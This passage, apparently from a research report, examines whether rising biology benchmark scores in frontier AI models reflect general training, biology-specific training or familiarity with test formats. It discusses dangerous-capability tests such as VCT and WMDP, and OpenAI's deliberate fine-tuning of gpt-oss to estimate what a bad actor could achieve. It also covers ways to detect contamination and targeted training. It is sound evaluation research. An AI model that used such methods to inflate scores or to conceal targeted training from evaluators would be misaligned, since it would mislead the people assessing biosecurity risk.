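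This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning without biology tasks can raise a biology score. But when the researchers removed parts of their method one at a time, the results suggested that much of the gain came from learning the answer format. Across all subjects, the smaller model scored 73.6% with the full method, compared with 60.4% for an ordinary version without tools. Without a two-part reward that scored an answer's format as well as its correctness, the model scored 60.2%, no better than the ordinary version, although it was still much better at mathematics (37.5% against 3.2% on AIME).

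That comparison isn't exact, because the ordinary version had already learned to follow instructions and the trained model started without that training. Still, a model can evidently get much better at mathematics without improving in other subjects if it hasn't also learned to use its tools and present its answers properly.

### When a gain is mostly format

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen model, each on 5,000 problems from a single field, and tested each copy on GPQA, where guessing scores 25%.

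| Training subject | GPQA at the start (%) | GPQA at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 9.6 | 36.9 |
| Puzzles | 10.7 | 29.2 |
| Logic | 8.1 | 21.5 |
| Mathematics | 10.7 | 19.6 |

The nine-point gain from mathematics practice and the 27-point gain from science practice could partly reflect learning to choose an answer rather than learning science, because every copy started far below guessing. A model that learned only to choose one of the four options would have gained about 15 points. The copies trained on mathematics and logic were still below guessing at the end. The science copy had direct practice at choosing an option, because its problems were all multiple-choice, like GPQA. It finished 12 points above guessing, which is a better indication of what it knew than its 27-point gain.

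The order of training mattered too. A copy trained on science and then on mathematics fell from 38.3% to 25.4% on GPQA, about the score expected from guessing. A copy trained in the reverse order reached 40.8%. Yang and colleagues describe the fall as interference with scientific reasoning, but the model may also have stopped answering in the required format. Either way, adding general training at the wrong point can lower a science score.

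The same test can measure mostly reasoning or mostly whether the model follows the answer template, depending on the starting model. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) sorted a model's mistakes on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, into faulty reasoning and correct reasoning with a badly presented answer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% to 19.6% and presentation errors from 1.8% to 0.6%, so better reasoning accounted for about seven of the 8.2 points gained. By contrast, the untrained model in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) scored only 13% on MATH-500, largely because it ignored the answer template.

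Researchers can reduce the problem by training in a different format from the test's. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained by writing open-ended answers to science questions, and a grader checked each answer against a list of criteria. The model's score on the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Multiple-choice practice can't explain this 5.3-point rise, but chance might, because two equally skilled models could differ by about seven points on the test's 198 questions.

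### A stronger general model against a specialist

In August 2025, OpenAI deliberately tried to raise gpt-oss's biology scores with extra reinforcement learning, to find out how capable a well-resourced bad actor could make the model. Wallace and colleagues report that its scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because its skill improved.

The specially trained gpt-oss beat a non-refusing version of o3, a more capable OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and did worse on the others. On SecureBio's four tests, the two models were about level on average. After the extra training, gpt-oss was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

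A stronger general model can therefore match or beat a weaker one trained for biology, as GPT-Rosalind-6 also did against GPT-Rosalind-5.5. But outsiders don't know how much biology training the stronger model had in either case. If OpenAI had included many biology tasks in o3's reinforcement learning, the comparison would be between two biology-trained models of different strength. The halved biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining might also explain a little of the gap.

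The Guru comparison avoids much of this uncertainty because researchers know what the models practised during reinforcement learning. Both 32-billion-weight mathematics-focused models outscored the 7-billion-weight Guru model on GPQA-Diamond, by about 6 and 15 points, although only Guru had practised science. They also led on a larger set of 1,000 graduate-level questions. Biology is a small part of these tests, but the results make the general-training explanation of o3's lead more believable.

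Aviary is the main counterexample, since its small model outscored Claude on DNA-sequence questions. Those questions are similar and depend on using a few tools correctly, so practice on some helps with the rest. OpenAI's internal tests cover a wider range of knowledge and troubleshooting, which makes it harder for a weaker model to catch up through practice.

### Three effects in one score

When a new model generation scores higher in biology, the developer's reinforcement learning may have improved its general reasoning, given it practice on biology tasks, or made it better at the test format. The open experiments only partly separate these effects.

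| Effect | Closest open experiment | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | Cheng and colleagues trained on other fields and tested on science | No separate biology score |
| Practice on biology tasks | Hsu and colleagues trained on biology questions | No equal run on another subject, and similar formats in training and testing |
| Practice on the test's format | *Where and What to Reward?* separates reasoning errors from presentation errors | Covers mathematics, not biology |

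OpenAI's run on gpt-oss isolates none of the three, because the company changed several things at once.

No public experiment at frontier scale has cleanly isolated the effect of biology practice, general reinforcement learning, or practice on the test's format. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 comes closest for biology practice, but OpenAI also trained it to refuse less. Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5 Pro shows the effect of more reasoning when a model answers, which is different from the effect of general reinforcement learning during training. No public comparison even roughly isolates practice on the test's format.

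Frontier models rarely ignore an answer template, so the formatting failures of small models probably matter little for them. But biology tests also have subtler conventions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, requires a model to select every correct answer. Practising such questions in law or history might make a model better at deciding how many statements to select, which would raise its virology score without teaching it anything about viruses.

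Researchers could separate the three effects with four training runs of equal length from the same checkpoint. The runs would cover each combination of subject (mathematics or harmless biology) and question format (the test's or another). The gain from mathematics in the other format would show the effect of general reasoning. Switching the mathematics questions to the test's format would show what format practice adds, and replacing mathematics with biology in the same format would show what biology practice adds. Hsu and colleagues have in effect already trained on biology in the format of their tests, so three more runs of the same size would complete the set for a model with 8 billion weights.

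## Can the pattern of scores across tests reveal the cause?

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model, but they can compare its biology scores with its scores in other subjects. If biology scores rose about as much as the others, general training may be enough to explain the rise. If they rose much more, the developer probably did something specific to biology. This comparison works well when a developer has trained a model on biology alone, but not when it has trained the model on many subjects at once, as the leading companies probably do.

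### The residual

To make the comparison exact, researchers fit a line through the results of many models:

log-odds of biology score = a + b × general ability + residual.

The log-odds of a score *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Researchers use it because points are harder to gain near the top of a test. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 90% to 93% both add about 0.4 to the log-odds. The number *a* reflects how easy the test is, and the slope *b* is how fast scores on it rise with general ability. The residual is the part of a model's biology score that its general ability doesn't predict.

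The research organisation Epoch AI calculates a common measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from dozens of tests, with GPT-5 fixed at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation above without the residual. Suppose a biology test has a slope of 0.08 and models with an index of 145 typically score 50% on it. A model with an index of 150 should score 60%. If it scores 70%, its residual is 0.45.

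Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, developed this kind of equation to forecast models' performance on difficult tasks. They collected standard test results for 77 models from 21 families and found that a single combined score, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within a family, this score rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. Scaling up alone should therefore move a model along this line, while biology training should lift it above the line. OpenAI reasoned similarly, but less formally, when it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini.

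The method works in at least one case where the cause is known. *TheBioCollection* (2026) trained one version of a model on general scientific and web text, and another on the same text plus a large collection of biology data. The biology data raised the average biology score from 0.385 to 0.499, while the average on five general language tests fell from 69.9 to 69.0. Because general ability hardly changed, nearly all of the rise in biology, 0.46 in log-odds, would appear in the residual. The general text had already produced a larger gain in the biology score, from 0.223 to 0.385, but some of that scientific text may have been about biology.

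GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a harder check because its known biology training would give a residual of about 0.4 on TroubleshootingBench but a slightly negative one on virology troubleshooting.

### How closely biology follows general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared safety tests, including WMDP, with general ability. They suspected that developers could present ordinary progress as safety work, because many safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. They gave 26 chat models a general score based on 12 standard tests and compared the rankings. The rank correlation between this score and the WMDP biology score was 0.875, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation with training computation was 0.911, among the 21 models whose computation they could obtain or estimate. (Both figures appear as negative numbers in their results, because they count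 a low WMDP score as the better one.)

The square of 0.875 is 0.77, so general ability accounted for about 77% of the variation in the WMDP rankings. Biology-specific training could explain some of the other 23%, along with chance. It could also explain some of the 77%, if the developers with the most computation also collected the most biology text.

General ability explains even more of the differences between models in textbook biology. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimates models' ability in many subjects and compares their ranking in each subject with their ranking in general ability. The rank correlation was 0.997 for college biology and 0.996 for high school biology, compared with 0.928 for college physics. The estimation method uses results from one subject to improve the estimates for others, which probably makes the rankings more alike than rankings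 based on raw scores would be.

High correlations are partly a result of comparing very unequal models. Ren and colleagues' set ranged from a model with half a billion weights to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the best score on the text-only part of the VCT had risen more than fourfold. Over such a long period, scores on almost any two tests will rise together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of its own tests, and also warned that a wide range of release dates can raise correlations. Cai's remark that trends in other fields line up with biology is also about the long run, not about two successive models from one company.

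Researchers also disagree about what "general ability" is. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted several statistical models to a large set of leaderboard results and concluded that the dominant factor in such analyses is often a proxy for model size. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that research groups have found one, two or three factors, mainly because they used different models and tests. If the general factor is mostly size, a residual near zero means only that biology improved as it usually does in larger models. Developers usually train larger models on more text of every kind, including biology, so the extra biology text could still have caused some of the improvement.

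Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can also inflate its general index by optimising their models for particular tests. A model with an inflated index would appear worse at biology than expected, even if it had received a good deal of biology training.

### Two versions of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares versions 5.1 and 5.2 of the company's most capable models. Its November 2026 table has one row clearly about biology, covering the design of new proteins that bind to a target.

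| Test | Version 5.1 (%) | Version 5.2 (%) | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design | 79.1 | 85.1 | 6.0 | 0.41 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions in many subjects) | 65.6 | 74.2 | 8.6 | 0.41 |
| FrontierCode (programming) | 32.4 | 49.1 | 16.7 | 0.70 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | 52.6 | 74.6 | 22.0 | 0.97 |

Protein design gained the fewest percentage points of the four tests, but in log-odds it rose as much as Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic gives percentages for both versions on 14 tests. Across these, the median rise in log-odds was 0.72, and only one test rose clearly less than protein design. On a quick reading, biology doesn't stand out, and general progress was more than enough to explain protein design's gain.

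That reading assumes that all 14 tests have the same slope. In Epoch's example, the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for the ARC-AGI puzzles. If a model's general index rises by five points, its log-odds should rise by 0.40 on WeirdML and by 1.05 on ARC-AGI. General progress alone could therefore produce differences as large as those in the table.

Suppose instead that protein design has a slope of only 0.04. The same five-point improvement would then predict a rise of 0.20, leaving half of the actual rise unexplained. An outsider can't estimate the slope from Anthropic's table, because it has protein-design scores for only three models, all of them Anthropic's. A line can fit two models' scores exactly, so it takes at least three to leave any residual. And if Anthropic trained all three on protein design, the fitted line would already include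 the effect of that training.

Anthropic could do the calculation much better. Its internal version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to third-party notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

The result also depends on the highest score a model can reach. Justen found that scores on three biology tests had levelled off well below 100%, which suggested that the tests were saturated and contained errors. If 10% of the protein-design problems were impossible, the highest possible score would be 90%. Measured against that maximum, the rise from 79.1% to 85.1% would be 0.87 in log-odds instead of 0.41, and protein design would have improved by more than the median test.

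The protein-design rise of 0.41 could also partly reflect chance. Anthropic's table doesn't give the number of protein-design problems, but if there were 100 and their results were independent, the 95% interval for the rise would run from about −0.3 to 1.1, which covers 11 of the 14 rises in the table.

Finally, the rows cover two different products. The protein-design scores are for Claude Mythos, while the other rows here are for Claude Fable, which is the same underlying model with safeguards that can block or limit its performance in risky areas. Anthropic reports that these safeguards lower Fable 5.2's score on Terminal-Bench-Science by only 0.7 points, but gives no such figure for Fable 5.1. If the older safeguards interfered more often, part of Fable's rise on that test or on Humanity's Last Exam would come from looser safeguards, and we would overestimate the general progress that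 we compare biology against. Humanity's Last Exam also contains biology questions, so its scores partly reflect biology ability.

### When every subject gets its own training

Even with exact slopes, no ceilings and thousands of questions, the residual would not measure how much biology training a model had received. Suppose that general training helps a model equally in every subject, and that the developer then adds targeted training in each one. The general index is an average over subjects, so it includes the average effect of all this targeted training. If every test has the same slope and biology is only a small part of the index, then

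change in residual = targeted gain in biology − average targeted gain in all subjects.

The invented figures below, in log-odds, show what follows.

| Case | General gain | Targeted gain in biology | Average targeted gain | Rise in biology | Rise in general index | Change in residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General training only | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Equal targeted training in every subject | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
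| Less targeted training in biology than elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Targeted training in biology only | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.3 |

An outsider cannot distinguish the first two cases, although biology training produced none of the biology gain in one and three quarters of it in the other. In the third case, biology training produced two thirds of the gain, yet the residual fell because the developer did even more for other subjects. Only the last case, which resembles the experiment in *TheBioCollection*, gives a clear signal.

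Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the same problem for AI progress as a whole. Benchmark scores look much the same in what it calls "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In a deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything. In a contingent world, developers have to work on each skill separately, but they improve them all because customers want them all.

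The piece also gives some evidence for the contingent world. After accounting for general ability, Epoch found a second, weaker pattern in the scores. Models that ranked high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. That matches Anthropic's known focus on coding. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models are still better at software engineering than their general index predicts, though in mathematics Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are within a point of the prediction. A developer's priorities can therefore show up in the residuals when they differ from its competitors'.

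Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as its general index (*Domain-specific ECI*). A biology index built this way could show a sudden jump or one company's models moving ahead, but not that biology had improved faster than other subjects across the industry.

SecureBio already has a suitable index, the Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as Epoch's general index. It is part of a dashboard that publishes biology results for models from nine companies over more than three years, with each test run under identical settings.

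Claude Opus 4.6 would be the most useful model to examine because Kauderer-Abrams described it as the first Claude model to undergo extensive biology training. If that training had a large effect, Claude's biology index should have jumped relative to its general index between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and other companies' models should not show the same jump over the same period. If there was no jump, either the biology training added little or Anthropic improved other subjects just as much. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

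Comparing companies at a single moment is less informative, because their scores are now so close. As of 5 November 2026, eight models from four developers had scores between 74.8% and 81.1% on Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a test of biological data analysis. Companies might well score this closely if they relied on general training, but also if they had all trained on similar biology tasks. The models also worked under unequal conditions. Claude Sonnet 5.5, in first place, used about 15 times as many tokens per test as GPT-6.1 Sol, which was second, 1.5 points behind.

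An outsider might instead look for uneven progress within biology, since a developer could train on drug discovery and neglect ecology. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) tested models on recent biological discoveries and found that their ranking was stable across sub-fields, with the GPT-5 series ahead in nearly all of them. GPT-5's lead is therefore unlikely to come from training on one narrow branch of biology, but it could still come from general ability or from broad biology training.

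### SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5

In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's external biology filters switched off. The later checkpoint's results were uneven, which makes them more informative than a uniform rise would have been.

| Test | GPT-5.5 score | GPT-5.5 refusals | Models that scored higher, leaving out refused questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | None | None |
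| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | None | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.4 (57.2%), GPT-5.2 (56.2%) and GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%), which each refused about 16% |

The new model's VCT score was the highest SecureBio had recorded, but it scored four points below its predecessor on World Class Bio. If general progress or broad biology training had caused the virology record, the World Class Bio score should have risen too.

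The split may have more to do with the kind of question than with the branch of biology. SecureBio modelled the molecular biology and pathogen tests on the VCT, which provides lists of possible answers. World Class Bio requires written answers, which SecureBio grades against a list of criteria. Practice with the VCT's format could therefore produce this pattern by itself. World Class Bio also depends more on facts that only a handful of specialists know, so better reasoning might help less there. GPT-6 Astra later showed the same pattern, setting a record on the VCT but scoring lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on World Class Bio.

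Refusals offer a simpler explanation for GPT-5.5's apparent decline. GPT-5.4's score of 57.2% excludes the questions it refused. If refusals counted as wrong answers, GPT-5.4 would score 48.0% and GPT-5.5 would score higher, at either 53.2% or 50.6%, depending on whether its published figure already excludes its refusals.

The right figure is probably between the results of these two scoring methods, because GPT-5.4 would have answered some of the refused questions correctly. If it had got fewer than about a third of them right, its score on the full test would have been below 53.2%. GPT-5.5 may have had the same knowledge as GPT-5.4 and just attempted more of the difficult questions.

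Claude Opus 4 shows how misleading refusal-corrected scores can be. It came out almost a year before GPT-5.5, yet its corrected score on the pathogen test was higher, based on fewer than one in ten of the questions. The questions it answered may well have been easier than the rest. Anyone who calculated a residual from that score might conclude that Anthropic had trained Opus 4 heavily on dangerous pathogens, even if the score was high only because the model had refused the harder questions.

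What counts as a refusal is also unclear. In one group of agentic tasks, in which the model uses software to work on a biological problem, GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused 23% of the time but usually still submitted a partly correct answer.

The four-point gap is also small for World Class Bio, which had 96 questions in this assessment. By the formula used earlier for gpt-oss, two equally skilled models could differ by about 14 points on that many questions, or by 10 if they tend to miss the same ones. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 53.2% ± 0.6, but that margin can't include chance variation from the choice of questions.

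Results for individual questions would allow a finer comparison. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the statistical method behind Epoch's index to tests of biology that could serve good or harmful purposes. It found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks. Either general or biology-specific training could produce that result, since models have little left to gain on the easy tasks. A more revealing comparison would use biology and non-biology questions that earlier models found equally difficult. If a new model improved much more on the biology questions, the extra gain could not be explained by biology scores rising faster with general ability. The comparison would still miss targeted training that the developer had applied equally to every subject.

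### Models trained with less computation

Outsiders can sometimes rule out scale without estimating a residual. If a new model scores higher in biology than the same developer's older model but took less computation to train, a larger training run can't be the reason.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, because it focused on expanding the later stages of training. If computation still predicted biology scores as closely as it did for Ren and colleagues' models, GPT-5 should have scored slightly below GPT-4.5.

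It almost certainly didn't, though the published comparison has a gap. *Biological weapons development*, part of TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists GPT-4.5 at 28% on the VCT. The models it ranks higher do not include GPT-5, but they do include three other OpenAI models that, unlike GPT-4.5, reason at length before they answer.

| Model | Release | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
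| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 28% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 37% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |

OpenAI released GPT-5 as its new flagship in August 2025, so the model probably scored at least as high as o3. If so, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 by 16 points or more with a smaller final training run.

This would rule out the size of the final run as the cause, but not general training. The later stages that OpenAI enlarged include reinforcement learning, which can be general, scientific or specific to biology. GPT-5 can also reason longer before it answers, and Justen found that extended reasoning usually raised biology scores in the two models where he examined it.

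The computation may also have moved outside the final training run. A company can use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and the smaller model's final run won't include that computation. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more computation in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, once experiments are included. It bases this on OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

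The argument works only when training computation falls, and Epoch expected the fall to be temporary. It said OpenAI would probably train its next flagship, GPT-6, with more computation than GPT-4.5. If Epoch was right, a larger training run is once again a possible cause of GPT-6 Astra's record score in virology.

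## Can experiments on the model itself detect biology training?

Experiments on a model can show that it was trained on the type of question a test uses, and sometimes that it was trained on the test itself. Outsiders cannot yet run an experiment that measures how much biology training a commercial model received.

The experiments outsiders can try depend on their access to the model. Anyone can send questions to most commercial models. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. With open weights, researchers can do both and can also see the probability the model gives to each word.

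### Giving both models the same practice

Suppose a new model beats an older one on a biology test because it was trained on similar questions. If researchers then train both models on plenty of the same practice questions, the older one should catch up. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried this with general tests on 56 open-weight models with 70 million to 70 billion weights.

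They first measured how far models trained after November 2023 were ahead of older models that had used the same amount of computation. They fitted the equation

score = guessing score + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *N*,

where *C* is the computation used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, α is how fast they rise after that, and *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The newer models' lead at equal computation is θ.

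The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same examples and measured θ again. For MMLU, the examples were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they were about 600,000 other mathematics problems.

| Test | Gap before practice (points) | Gap after practice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
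| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MMLU Pro (a harder MMLU) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The older models gained far more from the practice than the newer ones, probably because the newer ones had already done much of it. To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately recreated the effect by fine-tuning copies of the older models. The copies then scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. Giving both groups further practice cut each gap to 0.6 points.

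The practice worked less well on MMLU Pro, which has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6. A biology version would therefore need practice questions that closely match the test's format, such as multiple-response questions for the VCT.

### Why a closed gap points to practice and not to leaked questions

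The practice questions came from other tests, so they could teach the older models how to answer MMLU questions but not which answers were right. If the newer models had been ahead because they had memorised leaked answers, the older models would have stayed behind after practice. The GPQA result is further evidence against memorisation, because practice closed the gap there too, and the test's makers restrict access to its questions.

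Changing the question format led to the same conclusion. Researchers normally run ARC, a school science test, and HellaSwag, a common-sense test, without showing the model the possible answers together. In that format, the two groups of models differed by only 0.1 and 1.2 points. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the same questions and correct answers but listed the possible answers together, the newer models were 12.0 and 11.4 points ahead. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats.

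Outsiders with only query access can give an old and a new model the same biology questions, once with listed options and once without. If the new model has improved only on the version with options, practice with that format is the likely cause. SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 hinted at this pattern, but they came from tests with different questions.

Formats also differ in difficulty. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became competent at retrieving facts in different formats. The model could complete a sentence with the right fact after 70,000 training steps and pick the fact from a list after 99,000, but it needed 868,000 steps for negatively worded multiple-choice questions. A new model could therefore improve in one format before another without any targeted practice. Comparing several pairs of models would help show whether a pattern is unusual.

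### What a remaining gap could mean

The MMLU practice set contained only about 30 million tokens. That is enough to teach a format but can't replace billions of tokens of biology papers, so if two models both train on the practice set, the one previously trained on many more biology papers should still score higher.

A result from another field supports this. *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared a model trained on fitness and exercise science with the general model Qwen3-8B. After both were fine-tuned on the same tasks, the fitness model was still ahead in all six areas tested, by about 12% and 16% in two of them. Even without this fine-tuning, the fitness model beat the general model that had it. The fitness model's developers reported these results, and its earlier training may have included exam-style questions.

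But a gap in scores can also remain without any specialised training. In *No Second Run* (2026), researchers gave several general-purpose models the same light fine-tuning. Their own model still averaged 28.7% on five tests of factual knowledge, long documents and learning from context, compared with 20.5% for a similar-sized Qwen model. They had checked their pretraining text for overlaps with one of the factual tests, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the lead on that test. The overall lead must have come mostly from pretraining, but the comparison doesn't show whether the amount of text, its quality or its subjects mattered most.

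Imitating a stronger model can also give a model a lead that remains after equal practice. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that versions of a mathematics model with extra reasoning training scored 27 points higher, on average, than the original. That figure came from scores in earlier papers, so different test settings may explain some of the gap. Equal practice removed nearly all of it, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, stayed ahead. OpenAI used earlier models to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra, so Astra could have a similar lasting advantage.

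A remaining gap in biology is easier to interpret beside the remaining gaps in other subjects, as in the residual method. Equal practice probably makes that comparison more reliable. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 tests, including several on school science and two on medicine. Two tests ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before this practice and about 88% after it. A single general factor explained 70% of the variation in scores before practice and 86% after. Unequal preparation apparently accounted for much of what had looked like strength in a particular subject.

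### Running the experiment on biology

Researchers could run the biology version in two rounds, using only harmless topics. First, both models would practise the test's format on questions about law or history. If the gap closed, the newer model's advantage came from familiarity with the format. If the gap remained, both models would practise biology questions that aren't in the test. If that closed the gap, the newer model had probably already practised similar biology questions.

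The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP biology scores of 78.1% for Code World Model, an open-weight model for programming, and 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, a general one. Experiments could start with this pair. The programming model may know less biology or have had less practice at multiple-choice questions, and the first round alone would help to tell which.

The practice set would have to be large enough that further practice helped neither model, because otherwise the newer one might keep an advantage. A collection the size of Hsu and colleagues' 345,000 generated biology questions would probably be enough, once screened for hazardous topics. A university could afford the computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to fine-tune all 56 models, or about 180 hours per model.

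The choice of practice data can change the result. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, and its score on a mathematics test varied by over 16 points depending on the collection. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that fine-tuning made several newer models worse, including Llama 3 8B, until they lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Anyone who finds that the gap between an older and a newer model has closed should therefore check that it closed because the older model improved, not because the newer one got worse.

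Many biology tests don't come with a practice set. Wang and Heckel therefore train the model on the test's own questions but reveal only one answer. The model first practises on that question, then attempts the others many times, and reinforcement learning rewards whichever answer it gives most often. This raised the score of MedGemma, which Google had trained for medicine, from 69.4% to 86% on a test of clinical diagnosis. Evidently, even a model trained in the right field can be unprepared for a particular test.

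The first step matters because when the researchers skipped it, another model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it would suit multiple-choice biology questions better than written troubleshooting.

The biggest obstacle is access to the models. Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers don't easily allow fine-tuning. Developers of commercial models also seldom publish how much computation they used in training, so outsiders couldn't repeat Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparison of models at equal computation. If a newer commercial model stayed ahead of an older one after fine-tuning, a larger training run might be the whole reason.

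### Looking for leaked questions

Other experiments test for contamination. The simplest uses unpublished questions, as OpenAI does in TroubleshootingBench. A model can't have memorised questions its developer never had, so leakage is unlikely to explain a high score on them. But OpenAI wrote TroubleshootingBench, so outsiders have to trust that it kept the questions out of training.

Researchers can also rewrite public questions. If a model does much worse when the wording changes but the biology doesn't, it had probably memorised the originals. However, it is hard to ensure that the rewritten questions are equally difficult. Rewriting can also hide contamination from developers. *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out in a review of earlier work that paraphrased test questions can get past filters that look for matching text.

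A canary string is a long random code that test makers add to their files. If a model can complete the code after seeing the first half, its training data probably included the file or a page that quoted the code. If it can't, the questions may still have leaked, because people often copy questions without the code. A developer that filters out every page with the code will still miss those copies.

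Membership inference methods aim to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. Most rely on the model assigning higher probability to text it was trained on than to new text. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that this difference is tiny in large language models because they are trained on each text only a few times. Most methods also need the model's full word probabilities, which commercial developers usually don't provide. He and colleagues designed a method that needs only the model's output text and found that it performed about as well as the others.

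*CheckMIABench* (2026) tested several methods for detecting whether a model has seen a text. It used Pythia, a series of open models whose training order is public. At one checkpoint, it compared texts the model had already seen with texts that came later in the same training run, so the two groups differed only in whether the model had seen them. No method did significantly better than chance at any size from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

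On one measure, the best result came on the smallest model, where a method correctly flagged about 2.5% of the training texts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. At those rates, it would flag two or three questions on a 100-question biology test if all of them had leaked, and one if none had. The advantage shrank in larger models.

Stronger methods exist, but they require researchers to train many comparison models with and without the text in question. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this for models of up to 1 billion weights in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They describe weaker methods as brittle and their success as almost arbitrary. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) gives a more favorable assessment of a simple method based on short word sequences.

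### Why a clean result doesn't rule out biology training

A model can pass all these contamination tests even after extensive biology training. If a developer hires biologists to write 50,000 new troubleshooting problems, none will match a question in the VCT or contain its canary string, but training on them could still raise the model's VCT score.

A developer can aim training at a test without training on its questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to rank pretraining documents by their similarity to examples from a benchmark. If a developer used examples from a biology benchmark, the method would favour documents on the same topics. The developer could then delete every copy of the questions and truthfully report that its training data contained none of them.

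New questions don't remove this advantage either. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested models that forecast series of numbers, using only data published after all the models had been released, so none of them could have trained on it. The models still benefited from familiarity with the type of data. Biology may work similarly, since a model trained on thousands of virology papers will be better prepared for next year's virology questions.

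Membership inference would remain a poor test for biology training even if it became accurate. Almost every large model has been trained on some biology papers, so finding a particular paper in the training data would reveal little. Outsiders need to know how much biology text the developer selected and how many times the model was trained on it.

### Tracing answers to the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it directly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test questions, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model because they don't have its data, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025).

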